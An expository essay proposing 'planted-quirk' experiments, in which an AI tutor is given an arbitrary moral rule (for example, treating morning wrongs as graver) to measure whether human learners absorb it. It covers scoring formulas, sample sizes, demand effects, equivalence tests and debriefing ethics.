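# Planted-quirk controls: testing whether people absorb an AI tutor's moral idiosyncrasies

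## Measuring better moral judgment without an answer key

A planted-quirk control is a proposed check for experiments in which an AI system teaches people about moral questions. Experimenters give the system an arbitrary moral rule, let it explain its verdicts to people, take the system away, and then look for traces of the rule in what those people decide on their own. Several published studies come close to parts of this procedure, but none seems to have run all of it.

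The check addresses a measurement problem. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether she may read her teenage son's messages, and the chatbot gives a verdict and explains it. A month later, she judges a question about privacy at work differently from how she would have before. She may have become a better judge, or she may have come to judge as the chatbot does, which is an improvement only if the chatbot judges well. The chatbot is an AI tutor, meaning any AI system that explains moral verdicts to a person, whether in conversation, as advice or in writing. The mother is the learner, the person who receives the explanations. An experimenter could test her afterwards but would have no answer key for scoring her judgments.

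Other subjects have an answer key. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can coach students for the GRE, the admissions exam for many American graduate schools. Each student took a 27-question pre-test in quantitative or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned students to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with an expert human tutor on a live video call, or an hour of educational videos unrelated to the exam. Students then took a post-test with new questions of the same kind and no help. Former exam writers wrote all the questions from scratch, because old ones might have been in the models' training data, and the tutors never saw the post-test.

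In a study of 2,383 students, those with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27. Students with human tutors gained 0.58 points more than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough to pass the researchers' test of equivalence, though the verbal section alone did not pass. The company Handshake AI ran and funded the study. Students took the post-test straight after the lesson, so it is unknown how long the gains last, and no group practised alone for the hour.

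Moral tutoring needs an unaided test, taken after the tutor is gone, because gains made with the tutor's help may not last without it. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which *StudentBench* cites, found that unguarded AI help in high-school mathematics raised students' scores during practice but lowered them once the students worked by themselves.

Moral tutoring studies cannot use the scoring from GRE tutoring research because they have no answer key. If a GRE student copies her tutor's method for percentages and gets the right answers, she has learned something useful, and researchers need not worry that she copied it. In moral tutoring, an experimenter can see that a learner has moved towards the tutor's views but cannot tell whether the change is an improvement.

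### Adopting a verdict and understanding it

Philosophers have a long-running dispute about taking moral views on trust. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes with no reasons, such as a friend's bare assertion that eating animals is wrong. Someone who believes the friend has the verdict. On Hills's account she does not yet have moral understanding, which is a grasp of why the verdict holds and consists largely of abilities. Write *p* for the moral claim and *q* for the reason. A person who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances,

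- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in her own words;
- conclude that *p* when she learns that *q*;
- supply *q* when she learns that *p*;
- draw the matching conclusion *p′* from *q′* in a case that is similar but not identical;
- supply the right reason *q′* when she learns that *p′*.

The last two are the most useful to an experimenter. Hills retells an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, a man sincerely opposed to sexism and racism who can spot blatant instances. He can sometimes see a subtle one after somebody explains it, but he can't recognize the next one on his own. Jones thinks Peter should trust the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, and she may well be right. But a test that asked Peter only about incidents his friends had already explained would score him far too high. The unaided test therefore has to use new cases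 that the learner did not discuss with the tutor.

Hills also thinks that people acquire understanding, like know-how, through practice and seldom by being told. An AI tutor gives reasons as well as verdicts, but a learner can memorise reasons too.

This account is harder to test than it looks because it makes understanding factive, like knowledge: nobody can understand why *p* if *p* is false. A learner who has thoroughly absorbed a false principle can still do everything on the list: follow explanations that use the principle, restate them fluently and extend it to new cases without a slip. She lacks understanding only because the principle is false, and the experimenter would again need the answer key to establish that. New cases can show whether a learner has a rule or only remembers a few verdicts, but not whether the rule is a good one.

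Paulina Sliwa disputes Hills's account in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. Adopting her view would not help the experimenter, who would then be trying to measure knowledge of right and wrong directly.

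### Measures that need no key

A ground-truth-free measure is a way to measure better moral judgment without a list of correct answers. Eight candidates follow, each with an invented example.

| Measure | What the researcher looks at | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with oneself | The learner's verdicts on the same case on two occasions | On Monday and again on Friday, a learner calls it wrong to read a partner's letters. |
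| Stability under order and wording | Verdicts on one case in different positions or phrasings | A learner judges a lie to a dying man alike whether the case comes first or last. |
| Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio | Variation between different cases, divided by variation across repeats of the same case | A learner rates a theft 8 and then 7 for wrongness, and a white lie 2 and then 3. |
| Agreement among learners | Different learners' verdicts on the same case | Nine learners in ten think that a nurse should report a colleague's mistake. |
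| Match with a later considered verdict | The learner's quick verdict beside her own verdict after long thought | A snap answer about eating meat matches the answer she gives after a month of reading. |
| Resistance to counterargument | The verdict before and after a challenge | A learner still sides with a whistleblower after reading the best case against him. |
| Blind ratings of reasons | Scores from judges who do not know how the learner was taught | Two philosophers mark an essay on organ sales without knowing whether its writer had a tutor. |
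| Self-reported insight | The learner's own account of what she gained | A learner ticks "I now see better why this was wrong". |

The CWS ratio is the only one with a formula. It comes from research on expertise, where the lack of a key is an old complaint: as the abstract of *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out, external standards are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts there. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau argued that any expert judge must do two things, tell different cases apart and treat similar cases similarly. The ratio divides a measure of how well the judge tells cases apart by a measure of the judge's inconsistency. If a learner rates *k* cases *r* times each, with $x_{ij}$ the rating of case *i* on occasion *j*, $\bar{x}_i$ the mean rating of case *i* and $\bar{x}$ the mean of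 all the ratings, then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\frac{r}{k-1}\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}{\frac{1}{k(r-1)}\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}$$

In a made-up example, a learner rates the wrongness of four acts from 0 to 10, twice, a week apart. She gives a white lie 2 and 3, a broken promise 5 and 5, a theft 8 and 7, and an assault 9 and 9. The numerator is 16.3 and the denominator is 0.25, so the ratio is about 65. A more erratic learner gives the same acts 2 and 6, 5 and 3, 8 and 5, and 9 and 10, and her ratio is about 3.6. The ratio has an advantage over simple self-agreement, because a learner who rated everything 5 would agree with herself perfectly without distinguishing between the acts at all. But if the first learner's scale were reversed, so that the assault got 1 and 1 and the white lie 8 and 7, her ratio would still be about 65.

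In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) checked the CWS ratio on tasks with right answers. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure, and their ranking by CWS correlated 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. The correlation was 0.68 for a group of golfers putting at a target. So the ratio carries some information about correctness, at least where everyone is aiming at the same thing. Weiss and colleagues nonetheless call a high score necessary but not sufficient for good judgment. They also tried agreement with the group's average answer, which tracked accuracy closely in both tasks, but they repeat the standard objection that people may agree on poor answers. This objection clearly applies to learners who have all had the same tutor, since their mistakes can have a common source.

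Ratings of reasons have a similar record. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, raters compared pairs of written solutions to problems with known answers. Experts preferred the reasoning that went with the more accurate answer 74.4% of the time, and novices did so 62.2% of the time. That is encouraging, but moral reasons seem harder to rate on their merits. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of moral reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Readers' trust tracked their agreement with the final verdict more closely than their detection of the errors, and they missed omissions more often than contradictions. Hiding which tutor a learner had does not solve this problem, because the rater can still see the verdict.

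### Judging competence by consistency or by process

Most recent work on these measures concerns the moral competence of language models, so applying it to people is an extension. *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AAAI-26 conference, covers 69 papers that evaluate this competence. Fifty-two of them (75%) compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as answers from crowd workers or experts, and only 28 (41%) tested consistency. The reviewers think these priorities should be reversed. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, so somebody has to combine a crowd's verdicts before they can serve as a standard, and different ways of combining them yield different standards. They would ask instead whether a judge's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, and whether the judge can give adequate reasons for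 them, treats similar situations alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Setting the acceptable range still requires a partial answer key to rule out monstrous answers.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, score a model from its behaviour alone, with almost no answer key. Its verdicts should stay the same when a scenario is paraphrased. As a single quantity such as the amount of harm increases, the verdict may flip once but should not switch back and forth. The model should not choose as if at random, and it should never take an option that every party and every authority concerned ranks below another. Nine leading models did badly, and rewording a scenario could alone shift the rate of a given verdict by as much as 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues describe these conditions as a floor, which seems right, since a coherent judge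 with terrible values would pass.

There is also some direct evidence that moral judgments can be consistent without being correct. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers constrained models to reason within a consistent ethical framework, and accuracy dropped by 7 percentage points. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) scores consistency and validity separately. It counts a verdict as consistent if it stays the same when the order of presentation is reversed, and it uses other tests for validity, such as whether the model sides with whoever is telling the story.

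The other school scores the reasoning. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning about the dilemma should contain or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, they had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. A rubric of this kind might let a rater mark a learner's reasons without endorsing her verdict, which ordinary raters struggle to do. But it is still a partial answer key, because it lists the considerations that count, and scores depend a good deal on its wording. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's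 own requirement of generality. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

### The imitator and the invented street

Researchers already suspect language models of passing such tests by mimicry. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, writing with colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, call this the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without any real understanding. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the phrase "moral ventriloquism" for 13 models that nearly all talked like the most mature moral reasoners, some of them while choosing actions that did not fit their stated reasons. (The paper itself treats the link to the models' training as a correlation.)

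The same suspicion applies to the people these models teach. A learner who had learned only to imitate her tutor might give steady verdicts, agree with the tutor's other pupils, have a reply ready for each objection, write polished reasons and feel wiser. She might even score well on all eight measures. If so, higher scores after tutoring would not be evidence of better judgment until someone had worked out how much of the increase imitation could produce.

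A planted quirk is an arbitrary moral rule that experimenters build into an AI tutor, chosen because nobody has good reason to accept it. It works like the fictitious streets that some publishers have drawn on their maps to detect copying. Two accurate maps of a town show the same real streets whether or not one was copied, but a rival who surveyed the town himself would not find the fictitious street, so if it appears on his map, he copied. In a constructed example, the tutor treats a promise made outdoors as less binding than the same promise made indoors. Careful thought about promises will not lead learners to this rule. If they later judge new cases without the tutor and are more lenient towards a man who broke a promise made in a car park than towards one who broke a promise made in an office, they probably got that from the tutor. This shift in their unaided judgments towards the quirk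 is called absorption. Absorption comes in degrees, and a few people might lean that way without any teaching, so the experiment also needs learners who never encountered the quirk.

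## How a planted-quirk experiment is built and scored

The design below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used for other purposes. In the invented example used throughout, one AI tutor treats a wrong as worse if someone committed it in the morning, and the experimenters want to know whether its learners come to judge wrongs the same way.

### Choosing the quirk

The quirk should depend on a feature that people give almost no moral weight. Time of day is a risky choice because lawyers have taken it seriously for centuries. As Anderson recounts in *From the Thief in the Night to the Guest Who Stayed Too Long* (2012), the jurist Edward Coke defined burglary in the seventeenth century as a crime of the night. He wrote that night "doth aggravate the offence" because people rest then and beasts go looking for prey. In 1951, 32 American jurisdictions still required night-time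 for the highest level of burglary, and the South Carolina Court of Appeals has treated night-time as a circumstance that makes a burglary first-degree.

Coke's reason has some merit, since a sleeping household is easier to hurt. Experimenters who want an arbitrary rule should therefore leave out burglaries and use wrongs that darkness does not make worse, such as breaking a promise or stealing a colleague's idea. They should also keep both times in daylight, for example nine in the morning and six on a summer evening.

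They should also pretest the feature on people who will not take part in the main experiment. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) provide a template in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* They asked 505 people in the UK to rate 30 features that a patient in need of a ventilator might have, from −3 (counts strongly against the patient) to +3 (counts strongly in favour), with 0 for a feature that should not count at all. For each feature, Chan and colleagues then tested whether the share of people giving it any weight differed from one half and whether its mean rating differed from zero.

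Both tests are necessary because a mean near zero can hide disagreement. A low expected quality of life after treatment averaged 0.03, but 59% of participants gave it some weight and they disagreed about the direction. Being a famous celebrity averaged 0.10, and over 75% said that it should not count. A planted quirk needs a feature like fame, which most people agree should not count. If half the public already thought morning wrongs were worse and the other half thought evening wrongs were worse, many learners would agree with their tutor before the lesson began.

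People may also say that a feature doesn't matter and then let it affect their ratings, so the pretest should include pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* used such pairs to study a distinction that philosophers take seriously, between a wrong done as a means to an end and the same wrong as a by-product. Participants rated the wrongness of cheating 15.5 when it was a means and 9.2 when it was a by-product. They also rated the means version worse for seven other kinds of violation, but four kinds showed no difference, so a pretest that used only broken promises would not show that the hour is irrelevant to judgments of theft.

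The acts should be ones that nearly everyone condemns. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether distance in time or space affects moral judgment, and analysed only acts that a participant had already called bad or extremely bad. The quirk can only aggravate an act that people already mind, but the act's initial rating must be below the top of the scale so that it can rise.

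### Building and matching the tutors

The experimenters build three tutors from the same language model. They instruct tutor A to treat wrongs committed in the morning as more serious, and tutor B to treat wrongs committed in the evening as more serious. The ordinary tutor has no rule about time. The three sets of instructions are otherwise identical.

Suppose a man reads his colleague's private messages. If he does it at nine in the morning, tutor A explains that the hour makes it worse because the colleague has to live with the injury all day. If he does it at six in the evening, tutor B explains that the hour makes it worse because the man had all day to reconsider. Both reasons are weak, and they should be about equally weak.

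Before any learner meets the tutors, each tutor rates the paired cases many times in fresh conversations to measure how strongly it shows its quirk. In the constructed example, tutor A rates a wrong committed in the morning 2 points higher on a 9-point scale than the same wrong committed in the evening, tutor B does the reverse, and the ordinary tutor shows no difference. The experimenters should also check the lesson transcripts, because a language model may drop an odd rule without saying so once a learner objects to it.

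The experimenters then check that the tutors match in everything but the quirk. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was an AI. A single researcher played both parts from a script. To see whether the two sessions were alike, the research team coded the tutor's language in the chat logs and compared the number of messages, words per message and session length. From the eleventh participant on, both conditions used an account labelled "Tutor", so that the researcher did not know which part they were playing. A planted-quirk experiment can use the same checks and should also count how often each quirk tutor brings up the time of day.

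Experimenters can match written explanations more closely than conversations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on short stories about people, then looked for the characters' habits in the models' ordinary chats. For one experiment, the researchers left a blank for a university's name in the stories and filled it in last, so the characters differed only in the university named. Experimenters could likewise write each moral explanation once and change only the sentence about the hour.

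There is some reason to match the tutors' manner. The models in *Story Imprinting* picked up an arbitrary habit from helpful characters in about 50% of conversations and from dismissive ones in about 10%. People may not learn as language models do, but if tutor A were friendlier than tutor B, nobody could tell whether its rule or its friendliness had caused the result.

### The lesson and the test

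In the constructed experiment, a learner spends 40 minutes on 12 cases. Six are set in the morning and six in the evening, and the wrongs in the two sets are equally serious. The learner gives her view of a case, and the tutor responds with a rating and an explanation that she can question. The cases also vary in place, weather and the people's jobs, so the time of day is not the only detail that changes.

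The participant then rates new cases without the tutor, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 9 (extremely wrong). Each case has a morning and an evening version, which are otherwise worded identically. The order needs to be randomised because it can affect judgments even though it should not matter morally. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied the order in which participants received information and made judgments, and reports recency and transfer effects.

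A learner who sees both versions of a story within ten minutes will probably work out what is being tested. To prevent this, experimenters can hide the pairs among unrelated cases, or show each learner only one version of each story, chosen at random, and compare the morning and evening versions across the whole set. The second method hides the purpose better but gives noisier results, because the morning and evening averages then come from different stories.

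She takes a second unaided test two weeks later, with more new cases, because a shift that fades the same day would matter little in practice. An experiment with opposed AI advisers suggests that moral shifts can last two weeks.

### What each group is for

Two groups of learners would be enough to detect absorption. The others help to explain it.

| Group | What its learners get | What it is for |
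|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | Moral tutoring with the morning rule | Compared with tutor B, gives absorption |
| Tutor B | The same tutoring with the evening rule | Compared with tutor A, gives absorption |
| Ordinary tutor | The same tutoring with no rule about time | Shows whether A and B moved learners equally far |
| No tutor | The same cases for the same length of time, without explanations | Shows what practice alone does |
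| Quirk-only tutor | Explanations that apply the morning or evening rule and teach nothing else | Shows how far imitation alone raises the ground-truth-free measures |
| Novel-distinction tutor | Tutoring in an unfamiliar distinction with good reasons behind it | Shows that a lesson of this length can teach something |

Learners without a tutor should work through the cases because practice might change their judgments by itself.

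The novel-distinction tutor guards against a misleading null result. If tutors A and B have no effect on learners' judgments, the learners may have recognized that the rule was unfounded, or they may not have been paying attention. The novel-distinction tutor therefore teaches something that learners have probably never considered but have reason to accept. In a constructed example, its rule is that a lie is worse if it discourages the victim from checking the facts, because it also takes away her chance of finding out. If learners apply this distinction to new lies but ignore the hour of the day, they were paying attention and being selective. If they apply neither, the lesson was too weak to test anything. If they apply both equally, the quality of the reasons made no visible difference.

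This tutor has no opposite, because nobody could argue equally well that a lie is better when it discourages checks. Experimenters therefore have to compare its learners with the ordinary tutor's, which is less sensitive, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Scoring absorption

A learner's quirk score is her mean rating of morning wrongs minus her mean rating of evening wrongs. Suppose she studied with tutor A and rates four morning wrongs 6, 7, 5 and 8 and their evening counterparts 6, 6, 5 and 7. The means are 6.5 and 6.0, so her score is +0.5.

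Suppose further that tutor A's whole group averages +0.5 and tutor B's group averages −0.3. Tutor A pushes scores up and tutor B pushes them down. If they push equally hard, half the gap between the groups is the size of the push, and the midpoint is the lean that learners brought with them. Writing $\bar{q}_A$ and $\bar{q}_B$ for the two group averages,

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_B}{2} = \frac{0.5 + 0.3}{2} = 0.4$$

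$$\text{shared prior lean} = \frac{\bar{q}_A + \bar{q}_B}{2} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{2} = 0.1$$

So these learners would have judged wrongs committed in the morning 0.1 points more harshly anyway, and their tutors moved their judgments by 0.4 points in one direction or the other.

Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on how strongly the tutors showed their quirks. The same formula applied to the tutors' own ratings gives their strength, (2 + 2)/2 = 2 points. The transmission rate divides absorption by it:

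$$\text{transmission rate} = \frac{0.4}{2} = 0.20$$

The learners took on a fifth of the quirk. If the tutors had rated the two versions 4 points apart and moved their learners by the same 0.4, the learners would have taken on a tenth of it.

With 100 learners in each group and a standard deviation of 1 point in the quirk scores, the gap between the groups has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100}$, or about 0.14. Absorption is half the gap, so its standard error is about 0.07, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.54. The interval for the transmission rate is about 0.13 to 0.27 if we know the tutors' strength exactly.

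That sample is large enough for a fairly big effect but would miss small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 390$$

learners. A group difference of 0.2 is an absorption of only 0.1, or a transmission rate of 0.05 for a tutor with a 2-point quirk. The experimenters should recruit more than 390 per group, because some learners will not come back after two weeks.

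Longer tests also reduce the noise in each learner's score. If noise alone makes the difference within a single pair of cases vary by 2 points, averaging over four pairs cuts the noise in the score to 1 point, and averaging over 16 pairs cuts it to half a point. Adding pairs does not reduce the real variation between people.

### Why the quirks should be opposites

A simpler experiment would leave out tutor B and compare tutor A's learners with the ordinary tutor's, but it would need about 1,570 learners per group instead of 390. An absorption of 0.1 separates group A from group B by 0.2 points but from the ordinary group by only 0.1, and halving a difference quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

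A comparison with the ordinary tutor would also confuse the effect of the rule's content with the effect of being taught a rule. Because Tutor A keeps mentioning the time of day, its learners may start to notice the hour in each story and act on a slight leaning they already had, which the ordinary tutor's learners never do. Tutor B's learners hear just as much about the time of day, so comparing A with B largely cancels this influence.

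*Story Imprinting* gives an example of the problem. The researchers trained a model on stories in which characters linked to elite universities argued for safeguarding future generations, while characters from less prestigious universities argued for helping people alive today. They trained a second model on the same stories with the universities swapped. When asked to choose between fictional charities, the first model picked the future-focused one 71.8% of the time and the second picked it 44.8% of the time. The original model, with no extra training, picked it 16.3% of the time.

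The first model differed from the original by more than 55 percentage points, but almost all of that difference came from training on the stories at all. A third model, trained on stories in which the universities were assigned at random, also picked the future-focused charity 69.2% of the time. Without this third model, a reader might have credited the difference to the elite characters. The gap between the opposed pair of models is smaller, at 27 points, but more trustworthy.

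Opposite quirks may not be equally easy to absorb. *Story Imprinting* dealt with a similar problem in an experiment where helpful characters started talking about bees, and dismissive characters about crows, whenever somebody told them not to do something. The researchers chose nonsensical habits so they could be sure where a model had got them. They then repeated the experiment with the bees and crows swapped, in case models find one easier to pick up. An experiment comparing a warm tutor with a brusque one needs the same swap, with half of each tutor's learners getting the morning rule and half the evening rule.

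The ordinary tutor's group shows whether one quirk tutor moved its learners more than the other did. If that group averages +0.1 in the constructed example, each quirk tutor moved its learners by 0.4. If it averages +0.4, tutor A moved its learners by only 0.1 and tutor B moved its learners by 0.7. Absorption would still be 0.4, but the midpoint of 0.1 would no longer be the learners' prior lean, and the experimenters would have to report the two shifts separately.

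*Story Imprinting* also suggests testing how far a quirk spreads. Models trained on stories about people who seemed to like or dislike spreadsheets, as opposed to giving emotional support, later chose spreadsheet tasks 66% and 16% of the time, respectively, an absorption of 25 percentage points by the formula above. The same models chose logic puzzles over finding comforting films or books 61% and 32% of the time, an absorption of 14.5 points, although the stories had never mentioned either task. A similar test for people would ask how much punishment a wrong done in the morning deserves, when the tutor had discussed only how wrong it was.

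These findings all come from language models that researchers retrained on thousands of stories. They are a good guide to experimental design but very weak evidence of how much a person absorbs in 40 minutes.

### Recognising, predicting and holding the rule

A learner may know perfectly well that her tutor was hard on morning wrongs and think it ridiculous. Another may have taken on the rule without ever noticing it. The test therefore needs separate questions:

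- **Holding:** "How wrong do you yourself think this was?"
- **Predicting:** "How wrong would your tutor have said this was?"
- **Recognising:** "Did your tutor treat some detail as important that you would not have expected to matter? Which one?"

Only the questions about holding the rule measure absorption. Experimenters should ask all of these before asking for any predictions, and should ask the recognition question last because it invites the learner to search for a hidden rule.

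The experimenters know what the tutor would have said, so they can score learners' predictions of its ratings and even pay for accuracy, whereas learners' own moral ratings have no correct answers to score against. Suppose group A predicts that its tutor's ratings will differ by 1.6 points between morning and evening, but its own ratings differ by only 0.1. These learners understood the rule but did not adopt it. If their own ratings differ by 1.5 points instead, they have either adopted the rule or are still answering as the tutor would. A learner whose ratings show the difference but who cannot describe the rule is perhaps the most worrying case, because she has no occasion to question it.

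*Sonic Sleight of Hand*, a study of how sound affects people's perception of a robot's movements, has a good format for the recognition questions. Participants first wrote down what they thought the study was about, then whether they had noticed any other difference between trials and, if so, what it was. The researchers then revealed that they had altered the robot's sound and asked participants how. Two people rated the answers without knowing which condition each participant had been in. Most participants had not detected the difference, and those who did detect it seemed about as strongly affected as the rest. So neither missing the quirk nor spotting it would show that a learner was unaffected by it.

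### How plausible should the quirk be?

Both absurd and plausible quirks can make the results hard to interpret. Learners will probably reject an absurd rule, but this gives experimenters little evidence of how they would treat an AI's subtler mistakes. If the rule is plausible, some learners will accept it because the tutor gave them a decent reason, and the experimenters will have counted ordinary learning as imitation. Coke's remarks on the night show how easily people can find a respectable reason for a rule based on the time of day.

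Giving tutors opposite quirks helps a little. Morning wrongs cannot be both graver and less grave overall than evening wrongs, so if learners follow whichever tutor they got, many of them must be mistaken. But each learner may have responded reasonably to the only argument she heard, which is a different failing from parroting.

A better remedy is a graded series of quirks, with different learners assigned to each. In a constructed series, a wrong is graver if

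1. the victim's surname begins with a letter from A to M;
2. it happened in the morning;
3. the wrongdoer had met the victim before;
4. the wrongdoer had planned it in advance.

The rules differ in plausibility, since almost everybody would defend the one about planning and almost nobody would defend the one about surnames. A fluent language model can make a weak rule sound better than it is, so the experimenters measure plausibility directly by asking a separate group how good the reasons in each tutor's explanations are. Each rule also needs a reverse version, though the reverse of the planning rule will be hard to make convincing.

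Researchers then plot the transmission rate against plausibility. If the rate is close to zero for surnames and climbs steeply from there, learners are mostly responding to reasons, regardless of how many adopt the rule about mornings. If the rate is nearly flat, learners are adopting the tutor's views whether or not they are plausible. A result in between seems most likely, and in that case the rate for surnames is the best available estimate of how much learners absorb without any reason. A single quirk cannot distinguish these patterns, which is a strong argument for testing a series despite the extra work.

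### Learners who guess the purpose

Participants who work out what a study is about may change their answers to suit, which psychologists call a demand effect. Giving the two tutors opposite quirks does not cancel this effect. A learner who guesses that the experimenters want her to copy tutor A will raise her ratings of wrongs done in the morning, and one who makes the same guess about tutor B will raise her ratings of wrongs done in the evening. The groups' ratings will then differ as they would if both learners had absorbed their tutors' quirks.

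*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers had deliberately revealed or suggested a hypothesis. On average, participants shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, about the size of the group difference that 390 learners per group can detect. In a new study, the shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, so demand characteristics might hide absorption or make it appear where there is none.

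More recent evidence from online studies is reassuring. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, asked 752 people to imagine being a vet who infects animals with diseases to find cures, and to decide whether to quit. Some read that the researchers expected participants to be more likely to quit than normal, some read the opposite, and some read no prediction. The cue changed what participants thought the hypothesis was, but hardly affected their decisions. Of those who read "more likely", 85% thought the hypothesis was that most people would quit, compared with 32% of those who read "less likely". In those two groups, 58% and 53% decided to quit, compared with 55% of those who had no cue, and the differences were not statistically significant.

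From their three experiments, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects of this kind are unlikely to exceed 0.20 standard deviations in either direction. A bias that small matters little when the effect being studied is large. In a planted-quirk experiment, however, demand effects can push groups A and B in opposite directions. Read pessimistically, the researchers' intervals, which extend to 0.13 each way, allow a gap of 0.26 between the groups, so a difference of 0.2 would not by itself show that people had absorbed the quirk. Forty minutes with an attentive tutor may also exert more pressure than a sentence on a screen.

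*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) replicated five political survey experiments with over 12,000 participants and found that revealing the hypothesis did not change the results. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the techniques available to economists and concludes that good design usually solves the problem.

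A well-designed planted-quirk experiment would include the varied details and unrelated cases already described, and perhaps a cover story. For example, students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* were told that they were testing a new AI tutor. At the end, learners could fill in the Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis scale, which *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* used for a similar purpose. People rate its four statements, such as "I had a good idea about what the hypotheses were in this research", from 1 to 7. Researchers take a mean below 4 as a sign that participants were unclear about the hypothesis.

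de Quidt and colleagues recommend bounding the effect where doubts remain. The experimenters would tell a random subset of learners outright what they expect ("we think that people who had your tutor will be harder on morning wrongs") and see how far the scores move. If an explicit statement adds 0.05 points, private guesses probably added no more than that. The wording should be fairly blunt. In earlier economic games, by Woodley and colleagues' account, the only cues that consistently changed behaviour were of the form "You will do us a favor if you do X", and those moved it by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations.

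### When no absorption appears

A non-significant difference between groups A and B does not show that learners failed to absorb the quirk, because the study may have been too small to detect the effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of these claims were based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test checks whether any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the experimenters set bounds, for example a group difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against each bound. If both are significant, they can reject any effect at or beyond the bounds. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly within the bounds.

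Suppose the equivalence bounds are ±0.2 standard deviations and the observed difference between the groups is 0.05. With 100 learners per group, the 90% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.28. The result is undetermined because the interval includes zero but also crosses the upper bound. With 429 per group, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.16, which is within the bounds, so the experimenters can call the groups equivalent for their purposes. By Lakens's calculation, 429 learners per group gives an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion when the true difference is zero. For the same chance, bounds of ±0.1 would require 1,713 per group, while 100 per group is only enough for bounds of about ±0.41.

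Lakens suggests that researchers with no other guide set the bounds at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Planted-quirk experiments usually allow a better choice. If the aim is to show that imitation did not cause a rise in some measure of better judgment, the bounds should be based on how much imitation would explain the rise.

The pretest also needs an equivalence test to show how neutral people are about mornings, because a mean rating that does not differ significantly from zero is weak evidence of neutrality.

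### Planting a rule and taking it out

A planted-quirk experiment tries to give people a moral belief that the researchers think is baseless, and it is most informative when the belief lasts. For their GRE study, Northcutt and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and consent from every participant, and they note that the study did not affect anyone's official exam record. A planted-quirk study needs both at least as much, but consent is harder to get right because describing the quirk in advance would ruin the test.

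The experimenters can be honest without being specific. Before agreeing to take part, learners can read that the tutor may hold some unusual moral views, that these may influence them, and that they will get a full account at the end. Woodley and colleagues took similar care in their experiment on political attitudes. They told participants that flashing images were designed to make them feel warmer or cooler towards their own political side, and then did flash a politician's smiling or frowning face for about a sixtieth of a second.

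Choosing a harmless quirk matters more than any choice of wording. Pretests of moral relevance don't show which quirks are harmless. Over 75% of participants in the ventilator survey by Chan and colleagues said that neither being female nor belonging to a minority race should count, so either feature might seem irrelevant enough to use, but planting a rule about either would be indefensible. Someone who leaves the experiment judging wrongs committed in the morning a little more harshly will probably do no damage. The cases should also avoid decisions that learners may soon face in real life, such as whether to report a relative to the police.

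The experiment must include a debriefing and measure whether it works. Experiments with false feedback have found that telling people the truth may not undo a shift, so a paragraph on the last screen isn't enough. The experimenters should name the rule, say that they invented it, show the learner her own morning and evening ratings side by side, and let her rate some fresh pairs with the rule in mind. Then they should measure absorption again and apply an equivalence test to any remaining shift. If some of it persists, they should give the learners another session. They should also try the whole procedure on a few dozen people before exposing hundreds.

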